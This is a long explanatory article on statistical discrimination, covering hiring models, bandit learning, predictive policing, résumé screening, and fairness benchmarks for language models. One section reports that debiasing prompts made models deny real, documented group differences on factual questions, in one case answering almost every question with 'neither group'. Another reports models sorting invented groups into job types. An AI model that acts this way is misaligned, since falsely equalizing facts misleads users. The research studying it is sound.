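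The experiment shows that a temporary policy can encourage training and still fail if employers are slow to notice the improvement. It could not produce a patronizing equilibrium, because training benefited only workers who were hired.

### How to detect a self-confirming gap

The records from group B in the hiring example fit two explanations. B's training costs may be spread evenly from 0 to 1, like A's, or 40 percent of B may have costs below 0.4 while the rest have costs of at least 1. While employers reject unclear results, both explanations give the same share of trained workers, the same test results and the same hires. If employers began to accept unclear results, training would rise to 80 percent under the first explanation and stay at 40 percent under the second. The existing records can't distinguish the two because they differ in how many people would train for a benefit of 0.8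 but not for 0.4, and nobody in B has yet been offered 0.8.

An auditor can start by checking how much training improves each group's chances of getting the job. In the example, it raises them by 80 percentage points in A (from 20 to 100 percent) and by 40 in B (from 0 to 40 percent). If the increases had been equal, unequal incentives from this employer could not explain the gap in training. A smaller increase in B is consistent with a self-confirming gap but doesn't prove one, because it would also appear under the second explanation. The auditor also needs to know which rejected applicants had trained.

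The next step is to change the standard and see whether people respond. Coate and Loury remark that an employer who understood the situation would test its beliefs about a group by trying different promotion standards. A single large firm can do this for promotions, because its staff know whose standard they face. A hiring trial has to include enough employers to change what people deciding whether to train can expect. These employers must announce the new standard before people decide and keep it long enough for a new cohort to train. Choosing the participating regions at random would help separate the effect of the standard from other changes.

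A company testing the new standard should measure the share of the next cohort that trains. The first people hired under the new standard decided whether to train while the old one was in force, so they will seem to confirm the employers' low opinion. In the example, employers lose 12 for every 100 members of B in that first round, and a company that judged the trial by those hires would stop it too soon.

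If workers may be responding to predictions by changing how hard they work, an employer can test for this with the method of the supermarket study, comparing the same workers' performance under different managers assigned more or less at random. This takes weeks instead of years, and many companies already have the shift records. The employer also needs a measure of the managers' expectations that doesn't come from the workers' performance.

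A temporary change would last only if the response to it were large enough. A rise in B's training from 40 to 45 percent would show that expectations affect behaviour. But accepting unclear results is profitable only if at least 50 percent have trained, so employers would return to the old standard when the trial ended, and the next cohort would train at the old rate.

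## Learning only from the people who were selected

Employers can keep a false low opinion of a group even when that opinion has no effect on how the group's members behave. An employer who wrongly expects little of a group hires few of its members, and so collects few records that could correct the mistake. Any fixed set of records can be missing outcomes, but here each round of decisions also determines which outcomes the next version of the model learns from.

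Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Exploitation means playing the machine with the best record so far, and exploration means trying another to learn more about it. A gambler who only exploits may give up on the best machine after two unlucky pulls.

### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

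*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) applies this idea to hiring. In the model, employers arrive one at a time, and each hires one worker from a pool of majority and minority candidates. They want the most productive worker and have no prejudice. They see each candidate's score and use shared records of past hires to estimate how scores translate into performance. They estimate this separately for each group, because the same exam result or recommendation letter might mean different things in different groups. In fact, scores translate into performance the same way in both groups and have the same distribution.

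Suppose each point of score adds one point of performance in both groups, plus luck with an SD of 2. From ten early majority hires, employers get an estimate close to the true slope of 1. The only two early minority hires have scores of 3 and 4, but both are unlucky and perform at 2 and 1. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / (3² + 4²) = 10/25, or 0.4. With these two scores, luck would produce a slope this low or lower about one time in 15.

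Each new employer sees ten majority and two minority candidates and hires the one with the highest prediction:

| Round | Best majority score | Prediction | Best minority score | Prediction | Hired | Expected performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 1.7 | Majority | 0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 | Majority | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 | Majority | 0 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 3.2 | Majority | 0.6 |

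The second and fourth employers reject the better candidate and never find out. Their predictions are accurate for everyone they hire, so checking new hires would not reveal the mistake. If scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations, minority candidates get about one job in 7,000, compared with one in six if the estimates were correct.

A single hire could correct most of the error. If the second employer had hired the minority candidate who scored 7, and that person had performed at 7, the estimated slope would have doubled to 0.8. But employers have little reason to look for the mistake. The best of ten candidates is nearly as good as the best of twelve, so excluding minority candidates lowers the average performance of hires by only about 3 percent.

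The size of the majority matters a lot. With two candidates from each group and the same mistaken slope of 0.4, a minority candidate would still get about one job in 13, because both majority candidates sometimes have low scores. Data from those hires would soon correct the estimate.

Komiyama and Noda prove a general version of this. They measure "regret", the total performance lost compared with always hiring the candidate with the highest true expected performance. When each round has one candidate from each group, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero. But when each round has one minority candidate and a larger majority pool, there is a substantial chance that no employer ever hires from the minority again, and expected regret grows almost in proportion to the number of hires. A majority pool of just over ten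 candidates is enough to produce this result over 1,000 hires, and a pool of twenty is enough over a million.

A group-blind model would have avoided the error in this example, because pooling all twelve early hires gives a slope of about 0.9 for everyone, which ranks the candidates correctly. But pooling would cause a lasting error if scores did mean different things in the two groups, as family history did in the cancer records. A sensible compromise is to start each group's estimate at the pooled value and adjust it as the group's own records accumulate.

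Unequal attention can also sustain a disparity when both groups keep producing data. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) models an online market in which sellers' quality changes over time and a sale may correct an outdated rating. Suppose a seller's quality switches between high and low once a year on average, and a sale corrects a wrong rating half the time. If sellers in one group make 16 sales a year and sellers in the other make four, the paper's formula implies that 90 percent of the first group's well-rated sellers are good, compared with 75 percent of the second group's. Buyers are then right to prefer the first group, and their preference keeps its sales higher, even though the groups are equally good and the rating system treats them alike. Whether this happens in a given market depends on how easily buyers find sellers and how quickly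 sales correct ratings.

### Paying for the missing evidence

In Komiyama and Noda's model, the employer who hires a minority candidate bears the risk, while later employers get most of the benefit. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy based on the upper confidence bound, which ranks candidates by the most optimistic prediction reasonably consistent with the records.

If "optimistic" means two standard errors above the estimate, the minority slope of 0.4 in the second round of the table, which has a standard error of 0.4, has an optimistic value of 1.2. The minority candidate with a score of 7.0 then has an optimistic prediction of 8.4. The majority slope is estimated from more records, so its standard error is smaller. Its optimistic value is about 1.35, which gives the best majority candidate an optimistic prediction of 7.0. A subsidy equal to the difference between the optimistic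 and ordinary predictions leads the employer to hire the minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda use a more cautious range because past results affect who gets hired. As records accumulate, the standard errors and the subsidy shrink.

This subsidy never quite ends, so they also design a hybrid that stops the subsidy once there is enough data about a group for ordinary variation among candidates to keep employers hiring from it and learning about it. The hybrid limits regret about as well, and its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires. It depends on employers learning from the records as a statistician would, which the employers in Dianat and colleagues' experiment largely failed to do.

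Komiyama and Noda also study the Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their version, each employer interviews two finalists and learns something new about both. If interviews are informative, a candidate with an unfairly low prediction can overcome it. But as long as the rule is in force, it sometimes excludes a second majority candidate who is a better prospect than any minority candidate. In their simulations, using the rule for the first 100 hires and then dropping it worked better than either keeping it or never using it.

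### When patrols determine where crime is found

Predictive policing can produce a similar loop, because officers discover some crimes only in the places they patrol. Computer scientists have modelled this with an urn of balls in two colours, each colour representing a district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to return.

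If the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely. There is therefore a one-in-five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90 percent of the patrols.

When crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Say a patrol discovers a crime on 60 percent of days in district A and 50 percent of days in district B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend about 55 percent of their time in A. If the urn is evenly split, A receives 55 percent of the new balls. But when A has 60 percent of the balls, it receives 64 percent of the new ones, because officers go there more often and also find more crime per visit. A's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising. The process can be slow.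 If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, A would typically have about three-quarters of them after 23,000 patrols.

The correction is to give less weight to crimes found in the district that police patrol more. When officers find a crime, they add a ball with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. With 70 percent of the balls in A, the expected number of new balls per day is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105 for B. This 6 to 5 ratio matches the ratio of crime, and patrols settle at 55 percent in A.

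Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the police patrol. If residents of each district reported a tenth as many crimes as a daily patrol there would discover, A's share of patrols would settle at about 73 percent instead of nearly 100 percent. If they reported as many as a daily patrol would discover, A's share would settle at 57 percent, still slightly too high.

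The police in this model have the evidence to correct their mistake, unlike the employers who have stopped hiring from the minority. They still send some patrols to B, so they could find the true rates of 60 and 50 percent by dividing discoveries by patrol days.

### Screening résumés with a bonus for uncertainty

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested exploration on the records of a large US company hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of them based on the résumé alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

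The economists trained a standard model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Their exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty to the same kind of prediction. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 30 percent with a margin of 5 points, and another has 25 percent with a margin of 15, the standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model adds the margin to the prediction, so it ranks the second applicant higher, with a score of 40 against 35. The bonus depends on how unusual an applicant's record is, including education and work history as well as race and sex.

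They then simulated which applicants each model would have chosen from January 2018 onwards, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters gave:

| Chosen by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring model improved on the recruiters in both diversity and hiring rate. Compared with the standard model, it selected almost six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interview, but its estimated hiring rate was 5 points lower. That gap is uncertain, because among applicants the company did interview, those favoured only by the exploring model were hired at least as often as those favoured only by the standard model.

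The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because nobody knows how most rejected applicants would have done. Li and colleagues inferred the rejected applicants' performance from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would be misleading if recruiters had screened out weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had little useful extra information.

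They also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Of those the exploring model scored highly, 8.5 percent were hired and 9.8 percent were Black or Hispanic. Of those it gave low scores, 6.3 percent were hired and 6.9 percent were Black or Hispanic. Following the standard model would also have raised the hiring rate, but only 4.5 percent of the borderline applicants it scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 percent of those it gave low scores.

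Hiding race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 24 to 14 percent and slightly lowered the estimated hiring rate. A standard model with quotas matching the applicant pool had a much lower hiring rate, about 10 percent. But these quotas were unusually rigid because they applied to every batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch regardless of how strong the candidates were. Quotas applied over a whole year might have lowered the hiring rate less.

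The study is better evidence that a company can explore without much loss in the quality of its hires than that exploring corrects false beliefs. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months they simulated, partly because they could update a model only with applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. When they simulated changes in applicants' prospects over time, exploring models did learn about those changes more effectively. They also measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased. Too few of the people hired had performance ratings to settle whether the applicants the models chose would have done the job better.

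### Language models and invented groups

A language model that makes a series of decisions and sees the results can get stuck in the same way, without further training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one job by choosing among four applicants, one from each group, then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

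The jobs fall into four types. One includes doctors and teachers, and another includes janitors and cashiers. The researchers measured how concentrated each group became in particular types, using an index equal to 2 minus the groups' average entropy. A group's entropy is 2 bits when its hires are spread evenly over the four types and zero when they are all in one, so the index runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting. Random assignment scores above zero because ten or so hires per group rarely divide evenly.

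To give a sense of scale, the last column below shows the share of each group's hires that would be in its main job type if the rest were spread evenly over the other three:

| Who assigned the jobs | Sorting index | Equivalent share in one job type |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 77% |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 | 90% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

The sorting neither improved accuracy nor lowered the score, because every possible way of filling the jobs had the same expected reward, 36 successes out of 40. The model therefore could not have learned from its score that its impressions of the groups were wrong.

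The sorting probably arises because an early success, which happens nine times in ten, leads the model to choose the same group for similar jobs again. In line with this, sorting generally fell when Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10 percent. Associations with the invented names don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers asked models to fill a single vacancy with no history, they found almost no link between groups and job types, and in the full game a group's typical job varied from one run to the next.

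Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without reasoning first. Models that did better on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes made up of separate questions, tended to do worse here. A developer who relied on BBQ could think a new model was less biased when it actually behaved worse over a series of decisions. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores may not hold for current systems.

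*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) found similar typecasting among AI agents identified only by number. Every agent had an 80 percent chance of success at every task, but the agents came to regard one another as suited to particular kinds of work. The typecasting was stronger when an AI "boss" assigned tasks based on past results than when assignment was random, averaging about 0.9 on the paper's index compared with 0.7. These were impressions of individual agents, so the experiment does not show that the agents generalised to groups.

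Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which the groups really differed. Each group had a 90 percent chance of success in its best type of job, 75 percent in its worst, and 85 and 80 percent in the other two. Afterwards, the models named the best group for a job 26 percent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because forty hires spread over 16 combinations of group and job type give only two or three observations of each, and eighty give five. That is far too few for any strategy to reliably distinguish a 90 percent chance from an 85 percent one.

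Telling the models more about the applicants reduced sorting by group. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The researchers assigned all these traits at random, so the models may partly have switched to sorting people by age or education.

Asking a model to be fair, or telling it that the city valued diversity, helped only in some cases. Including diversity in the reward worked best. For each hire, the mayor gave a bonus of 1 / (1 + n) points, where n was the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. The first hire from a group for a type of job therefore earned one extra point, as much as a success did, and the second earned half a point. Almost every model then sorted less than random assignment would, although Gemini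 2.5 Flash still showed clear sorting.

Wu and colleagues found that when groups really did suit different jobs, that bonus lowered the success rate because it discouraged correct choices. A bonus for uncertainty would avoid much of this loss over a long series of decisions, since it shrinks as evidence about each group accumulates, so that later choices depend on any real differences.

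## Sorting the questions a language model is asked about groups

A hiring model makes one kind of decision repeatedly, but people ask a general-purpose language model for many different things. The same statistic about a group can fully answer one request and be irrelevant to another. Some well-known failures come from applying a standard that suits one kind of request to a different kind. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *FACT-OR-FAIR* that Google suspended its Gemini image generator in February 2024 after it produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis. Racial variety might suit pictures of unnamed office workers, but it made these pictures of historical soldiers inaccurate.

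### Four kinds of request

Most requests about groups ask for a fact about a population, an estimate about one person, a recommendation or decision, or a depiction such as a story. These checks, taken in order, tell them apart:

1. If the user asks what to do, or will clearly use the answer to decide how to treat someone, it is a decision, even if the user phrases it as a question of fact.
2. If it asks what is true of a particular real person, it is an estimate.
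3. If it asks for invented people or scenes, it is a depiction.
4. If a good enough table of statistics could answer it, it is a population fact.

The check for decisions comes first because people often ask for a fact or an estimate as a step toward a decision. A long prompt may contain several requests, and each needs its own answer.

Suppose a sleep disorder affects 20 percent of working-age men and 10 percent of working-age women, and makes people drowsy while driving. All four kinds of request can involve these two numbers.

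"Is this disorder more common in men?" is a question about a population, and statistics alone can answer it: yes, about twice as common. A model that says the rates are equal in order to seem fair is wrong. A good answer also gives the place, date and method of measurement. If doctors test men for the disorder more readily, the gap in diagnoses will overstate the gap in illness, just as arrest rates can misstate rates of offending.

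A user who asks "My brother snores and is tired all day. Does he have it?" wants an estimate. The model should start with the rate among men, adjust it for the brother's symptoms, and give a rough probability along with a suggestion that he get tested.

"I run a trucking company. Should I stop hiring men because of this disorder?" asks for a decision, and the answer is no. In the United States, Title VII forbids this even if the statistics are accurate, as in the *Manhart* pension case. The policy would also work badly, because 80 of every 100 men turned away would not have the disorder, while 10 of every 100 women hired would. The statistics are a reason to have drivers tested, at whatever stage the law allows, but not a reason to prefer women. Other decisions can properly depend on the group. A clinic with few appointments might screen men first, for example, and adding race similarly improved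 the prediction of colorectal cancer. The statistics are the same for the clinic and the trucking company, so the difference must come from the purpose of the decision and the rules that govern it.

"Write a short story about a truck driver with this disorder" is a request for a depiction, and neither sex would be incorrect. If men and women drove trucks in equal numbers, two-thirds of the drivers with the disorder would be men, but a single character can't reflect that proportion. A model that always chose the more likely sex would write only about men and so exaggerate the real difference. It could instead make the driver a man in two-thirds of its stories, or in half of them, and the statistics don't determine which is better. The statistics matter more when the user sets the story in a real time and place, as with the pictures of Nazis.

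*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) treats storytelling as underspecified, because the prompt leaves open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One remedy is to let the user choose, and the paper gives the example of Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender.

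### Estimating something about one person

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with individual evidence. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with the trait / chance of the evidence without it)

Suppose 20 percent of men and 10 percent of women have a disorder, which is odds of 1/4 for a man and 1/9 for a woman. A screening test comes back positive for 90 percent of people with the disorder and 10 percent of people without it, so a positive result is nine times as likely if the disorder is present. After a positive result, a man's odds are 1/4 × 9 = 9/4, a 69 percent chance, and a woman's are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a 50 percent chance. With a better test, whose positive result is 99 times as likely if the disorder is present, the chances are 96 percent for a man and 92 percent for a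 woman.

| Individual evidence | Man | Woman | Same-evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Positive result, 9 times likelier with the disorder | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| Positive result, 99 times likelier with the disorder | 96% | 92% | 4 points |
| Negative result, 9 times likelier without the disorder | 2.7% | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

In the earlier model with test scores, a more reliable test always narrowed the same-evidence gap. Here, a positive result from the weaker test nearly doubles it. This happens because a man's odds are 2.25 times a woman's in every row, and a fixed odds ratio produces the largest gap when the probabilities are near 50%. But most people test negative, and for them the gap almost disappears. These results assume that the test works equally well for both sexes, which would need to be checked.

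A base rate rarely justifies a flat assertion about a person. If a model knew only that someone was a man, "he has the disorder" would be false 80 percent of the time and "he doesn't have it" would be false 20 percent of the time. If a flat assertion should be at least 95 percent likely to be true, the evidence must be 76 times as likely with the disorder as without it to justify "he has it", and 171 times as likely to justify "she has it".

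Even a very high base rate may not justify a flat statement about an individual case. A lottery ticket is almost certain to lose, but it would be odd to tell its owner "your ticket lost" before the draw results are known, because that implies some knowledge about that ticket. "Almost all tickets lose" is accurate and doesn't imply this. Similarly, a model can give the rate for men without implying any knowledge of the brother.

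### Whether an accurate inference can wrong someone

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can wrong someone simply by drawing a conclusion about them from accurate group statistics. Tamar Gendler raised the problem in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), using an incident involving the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Few of the club's members were Black, but many of its attendants were. Gendler thinks that anyone who lives in a society with such patterns must either ignore the base rates and lose information, or absorb them and then work at resisting the associations that come with them.

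The incident is a poor example of accurate inference, though. Franklin told the woman that the club's attendants all wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Even if nine in ten Black men in the building were attendants, a man without a uniform was almost certainly a member or a guest. She insulted him, and she also made an error under Bayes' rule by ignoring strong evidence about him as an individual.

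Alex Madva replied to Gendler in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* (2016) that knowledge of a stereotype does harm when it comes to mind where it isn't relevant, and that merely having the knowledge does not. A person who could keep it out of mind in those situations would therefore escape the dilemma. This standard is also useful for a language model, which needs the statistics to answer questions about populations but should be able to leave them out of decisions they ought not to affect.

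In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers a case in which the inference seems sound. Someone concludes from real evidence about average tips that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu argues that the belief itself can wrong the diner, even if it is true, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them. She defends a form of moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect whether the evidence is good enough to justify a belief.

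A modest version of this view raises the standard of evidence for beliefs that could wrong someone. Suppose a 90 percent chance is normally enough for belief, but a morally risky belief needs 99 percent. The man and the woman who tested positive on the better test, at 96 and 92 percent, would meet the normal standard but not the stricter one. Their probabilities would not change, so a model could still report "96 percent" for the man but could not say "he has it". Sarah Moss argues in *Moral Encroachment* (2018) that moral considerations can bear on probabilities too. Her version is harder to combine with calibration, since it could count against reporting an accurate 69 percent.

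Critics object that the moral stakes of a belief do not affect whether it is true. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner argues that one can explain what is morally wrong with such beliefs without changing the standards of evidence. She thinks their moral status depends on the wider understanding they are part of. For instance, two people might both think that a woman at a law firm is probably an assistant, but only one of them might know why so few of the lawyers are women and quickly notice signs that this woman is a lawyer.

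In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Jessie Munton looks for a non-moral flaw in accurate generalisations. She separates a generalisation's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far it extends to other people and circumstances. Someone can have the right figure but be wrong about where it applies. In Coate and Loury's hiring model, for example, the figure of 67 percent for disadvantaged workers with unclear results was accurate only while employers rejected them, so treating it as a fixed trait of the group would be the mistake Munton describes.

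Her account is the easiest to apply to a language model because it doesn't require deciding whether a model has beliefs. Applying it means checking whether an answer uses a statistic outside the population and conditions it came from. The account doesn't resolve Basu's hardest case, in which the believer knows the statistic's limits and the inference is still sound, but that case matters for few of the answers a model gives. On any of these views, a base rate of 20 percent doesn't justify telling someone that a particular man has the disorder, and a user who asks how common the disorder is among men should get the figure.

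### Testing whether models notice relevant differences

Researchers have mostly tested language models for fairness by changing the group in a prompt and checking that the answer stays the same. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such tests and found that a model that ignored all group differences would do well on 32 of them. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to measure what they call difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. The groups differ in a relevant way in half of each set, and the right answer in the other half is to treat them the same.

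Four sets contain questions about facts, including the religious make-up of countries, who works in which occupation and what US law allows. One legal question is about which headwear a clothing store with a no-hats rule may forbid a job applicant to wear. The store may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice. The answers in the other four sets depend on values. Those questions are about which of two assumptions would be more harmful, which of two phrases is more harmful, whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind these sets and advise against averaging the scores.

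The difference-awareness score is the share of "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. The context-awareness score falls when the model picks a group on a "same" question, where it should treat the groups alike. If a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the "same" questions, it scores 60 percent for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200), or 75 percent, for context awareness.

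The ten models Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024 are now outdated, but one result is still instructive. They added standard debiasing prompts, which tell a model to avoid bias, to the questions they gave three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in almost every case. It fell most on the value questions, but it also fell on the factual sets, except one about which religious groups could claim asylum. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

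Some of the fault lies in the prompts. One included the statement that it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". This is close to the right instruction for a hiring decision but makes no sense for a question about employment statistics. A developer who puts it in front of every request should expect factual errors.

Newer models can still react this way, at least on value questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the four value sets. On the questions about extra help with entering an occupation, one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, picked the right group in 77 percent of the "different" cases. When they told it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, the figure fell to 5 percent, and it answered nearly every question in the set by saying neither group needed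 help.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models often detect relevant differences but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. To test this, they used a two-step method in which the model first classified whether group membership mattered in the case, then answered the question. This method had the best difference-awareness score of the five tested in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

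But the method also made models more likely to see differences where there were none. Overall accuracy, which counts both halves of each set, gives a fuller picture. These are the figures for GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Question set | Direct answer | Model decides first whether groups differ | Researchers supply the correct first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful assumption | 57.1% | 68.9% | 72.8% |
| More harmful phrase | 59.5% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
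| Extra help to enter an occupation | 60.4% | 51.9% | 85.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 67.9% | 60.5% | 82.3% |

On the occupation questions, GPT-5.6-Luna classified group membership as relevant in 97 percent of cases, when the correct share was half. Its accuracy rose from 77 to 90 percent on the "different" questions but fell from about 44 to 14 percent on the "same" questions. The last column shows how much correct sorting can help. A developer who adds a sorting step therefore needs to test it separately.

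The experiment has two limits. Zhang and colleagues restricted answers to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models could not reason in writing as they normally would. Scores on these questions also depend heavily on presentation. Tang, Truong and colleagues gave models the same questions in 22 formats, varying only how the answer choices looked and whether the answer came before or after the explanation (*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, 2026). On the harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5's difference-awareness score ranged from 14 to 40 percent. That 26-point range is about as large as GPT-5.6-Luna's gain on the same set when it decided first, which was from 17 to 42 percent.

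The question format also affected scores on the factual sets. GPT-5.5 scored between 85 and 90 percent on the occupation facts in every format, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 62 to 87 percent. A buyer comparing two models on one format could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Developers can also train a model to notice differences. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 39.0 to 68.8 percent. They found that training for accuracy alone could make the model's explanations more harmful even as its answers improved, so they added a stage that found and repaired the harmful explanations. They measured harm partly with toxicity detectors not designed for answers that must mention demographic groups, so those measurements are less reliable than the gain in accuracy.

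### When factual accuracy limits even-handedness

Huang and colleagues prove that a model cannot both give highly accurate answers and spread those same answers evenly over groups. This result is much narrower than the claim that a truthful model must be unfair.

Take a question with k possible answers, such as which of four racial groups has the highest poverty rate. Let a be the share of the time that the model gives the correct answer. Huang and colleagues measure evenness by entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when the model names every group equally often and 0 when it always names the same one. For a given a, the answers are as even as possible when the model divides its errors equally among the k − 1 wrong groups, each of which then gets a share of (1 − a)/(k − 1). This gives the bound

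maximum evenness = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With four groups, it works out as follows:

| Share of correct answers | Maximum evenness |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 |

For a question about a population fact, an evenness of zero is not a defect, because the correct answer names one group. A model that named the other groups just as often would be guessing.

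Evenness matters more in Huang and colleagues' other type of question, which they call subjective. They describe four invented people by name, age, gender and race, and ask, for example, which of them a security guard should think least likely to have shoplifted. They want the model to choose at random, because nothing in the descriptions is evidence of what any of them did.

The bound applies separately to each set of answers, so it allows a model to always answer the poverty question correctly and also choose evenly among the four shoppers. The models that Huang and colleagues tested, now long out of date, already came close to doing both for gender. GPT-4o answered 96 percent of factual questions about men and women correctly and scored 98 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones.

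GPT-4o answered only 55 percent of factual questions about race correctly, mostly because it kept repeating the same wrong answers. Even-handedness does not explain the errors, since the model's evenness score was 0.04 and the bound would have allowed about 0.86.

Accuracy and evenness can still conflict on the subjective questions if the base rates really differ. Suppose one of two shoppers stole something, and the only evidence is that 20 percent of one shopper's group and 10 percent of the other's steal. Always naming the first shopper would be right 69 percent of the time, while choosing at random would be right half the time, so evenness reduces accuracy here. But the conflict arises because the model has to name someone. If it can answer freely, it can say that the evidence doesn't identify the thief, and give the odds if the user has a good reason to want them. If a guard is asking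 whom to search, the request is for a decision, and the group rates don't justify a search.

### What developers and the US government ask for

Developers' published rules for how their models should behave cover parts of the problem. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Businesses and users can override many defaults but not the highest rules, which require models to avoid breaking the law, among other things. Those rules should prevent a trucking company from using a model to reject every male applicant. The document also says that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". It lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as a type of error and suggests expressing uncertainty as one safeguard.

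The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists rules headed "Uphold fairness" and "Assume an objective point of view" from an earlier edition of the Model Spec. The fairness rule, to treat similar cases similarly, is sensible, but people disagree about whether a man and a woman with the same positive test result are similar cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to questions like "Why are men such dangerous drivers?", where the model should check the generalisation before explaining it.

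Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Claude is meant to express calibrated uncertainty and to weigh equal and fair treatment among other values. The constitution also bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to discriminate illegally against their users.

Written rules leave a lot undecided. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests, on all sorts of subjects, that set one value against another, and gave them to twelve models. They found contradictions between principles in OpenAI's rules. When three of the models judged whether answers complied with those rules, each pair agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

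On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not apply to the models that companies offer to the public.

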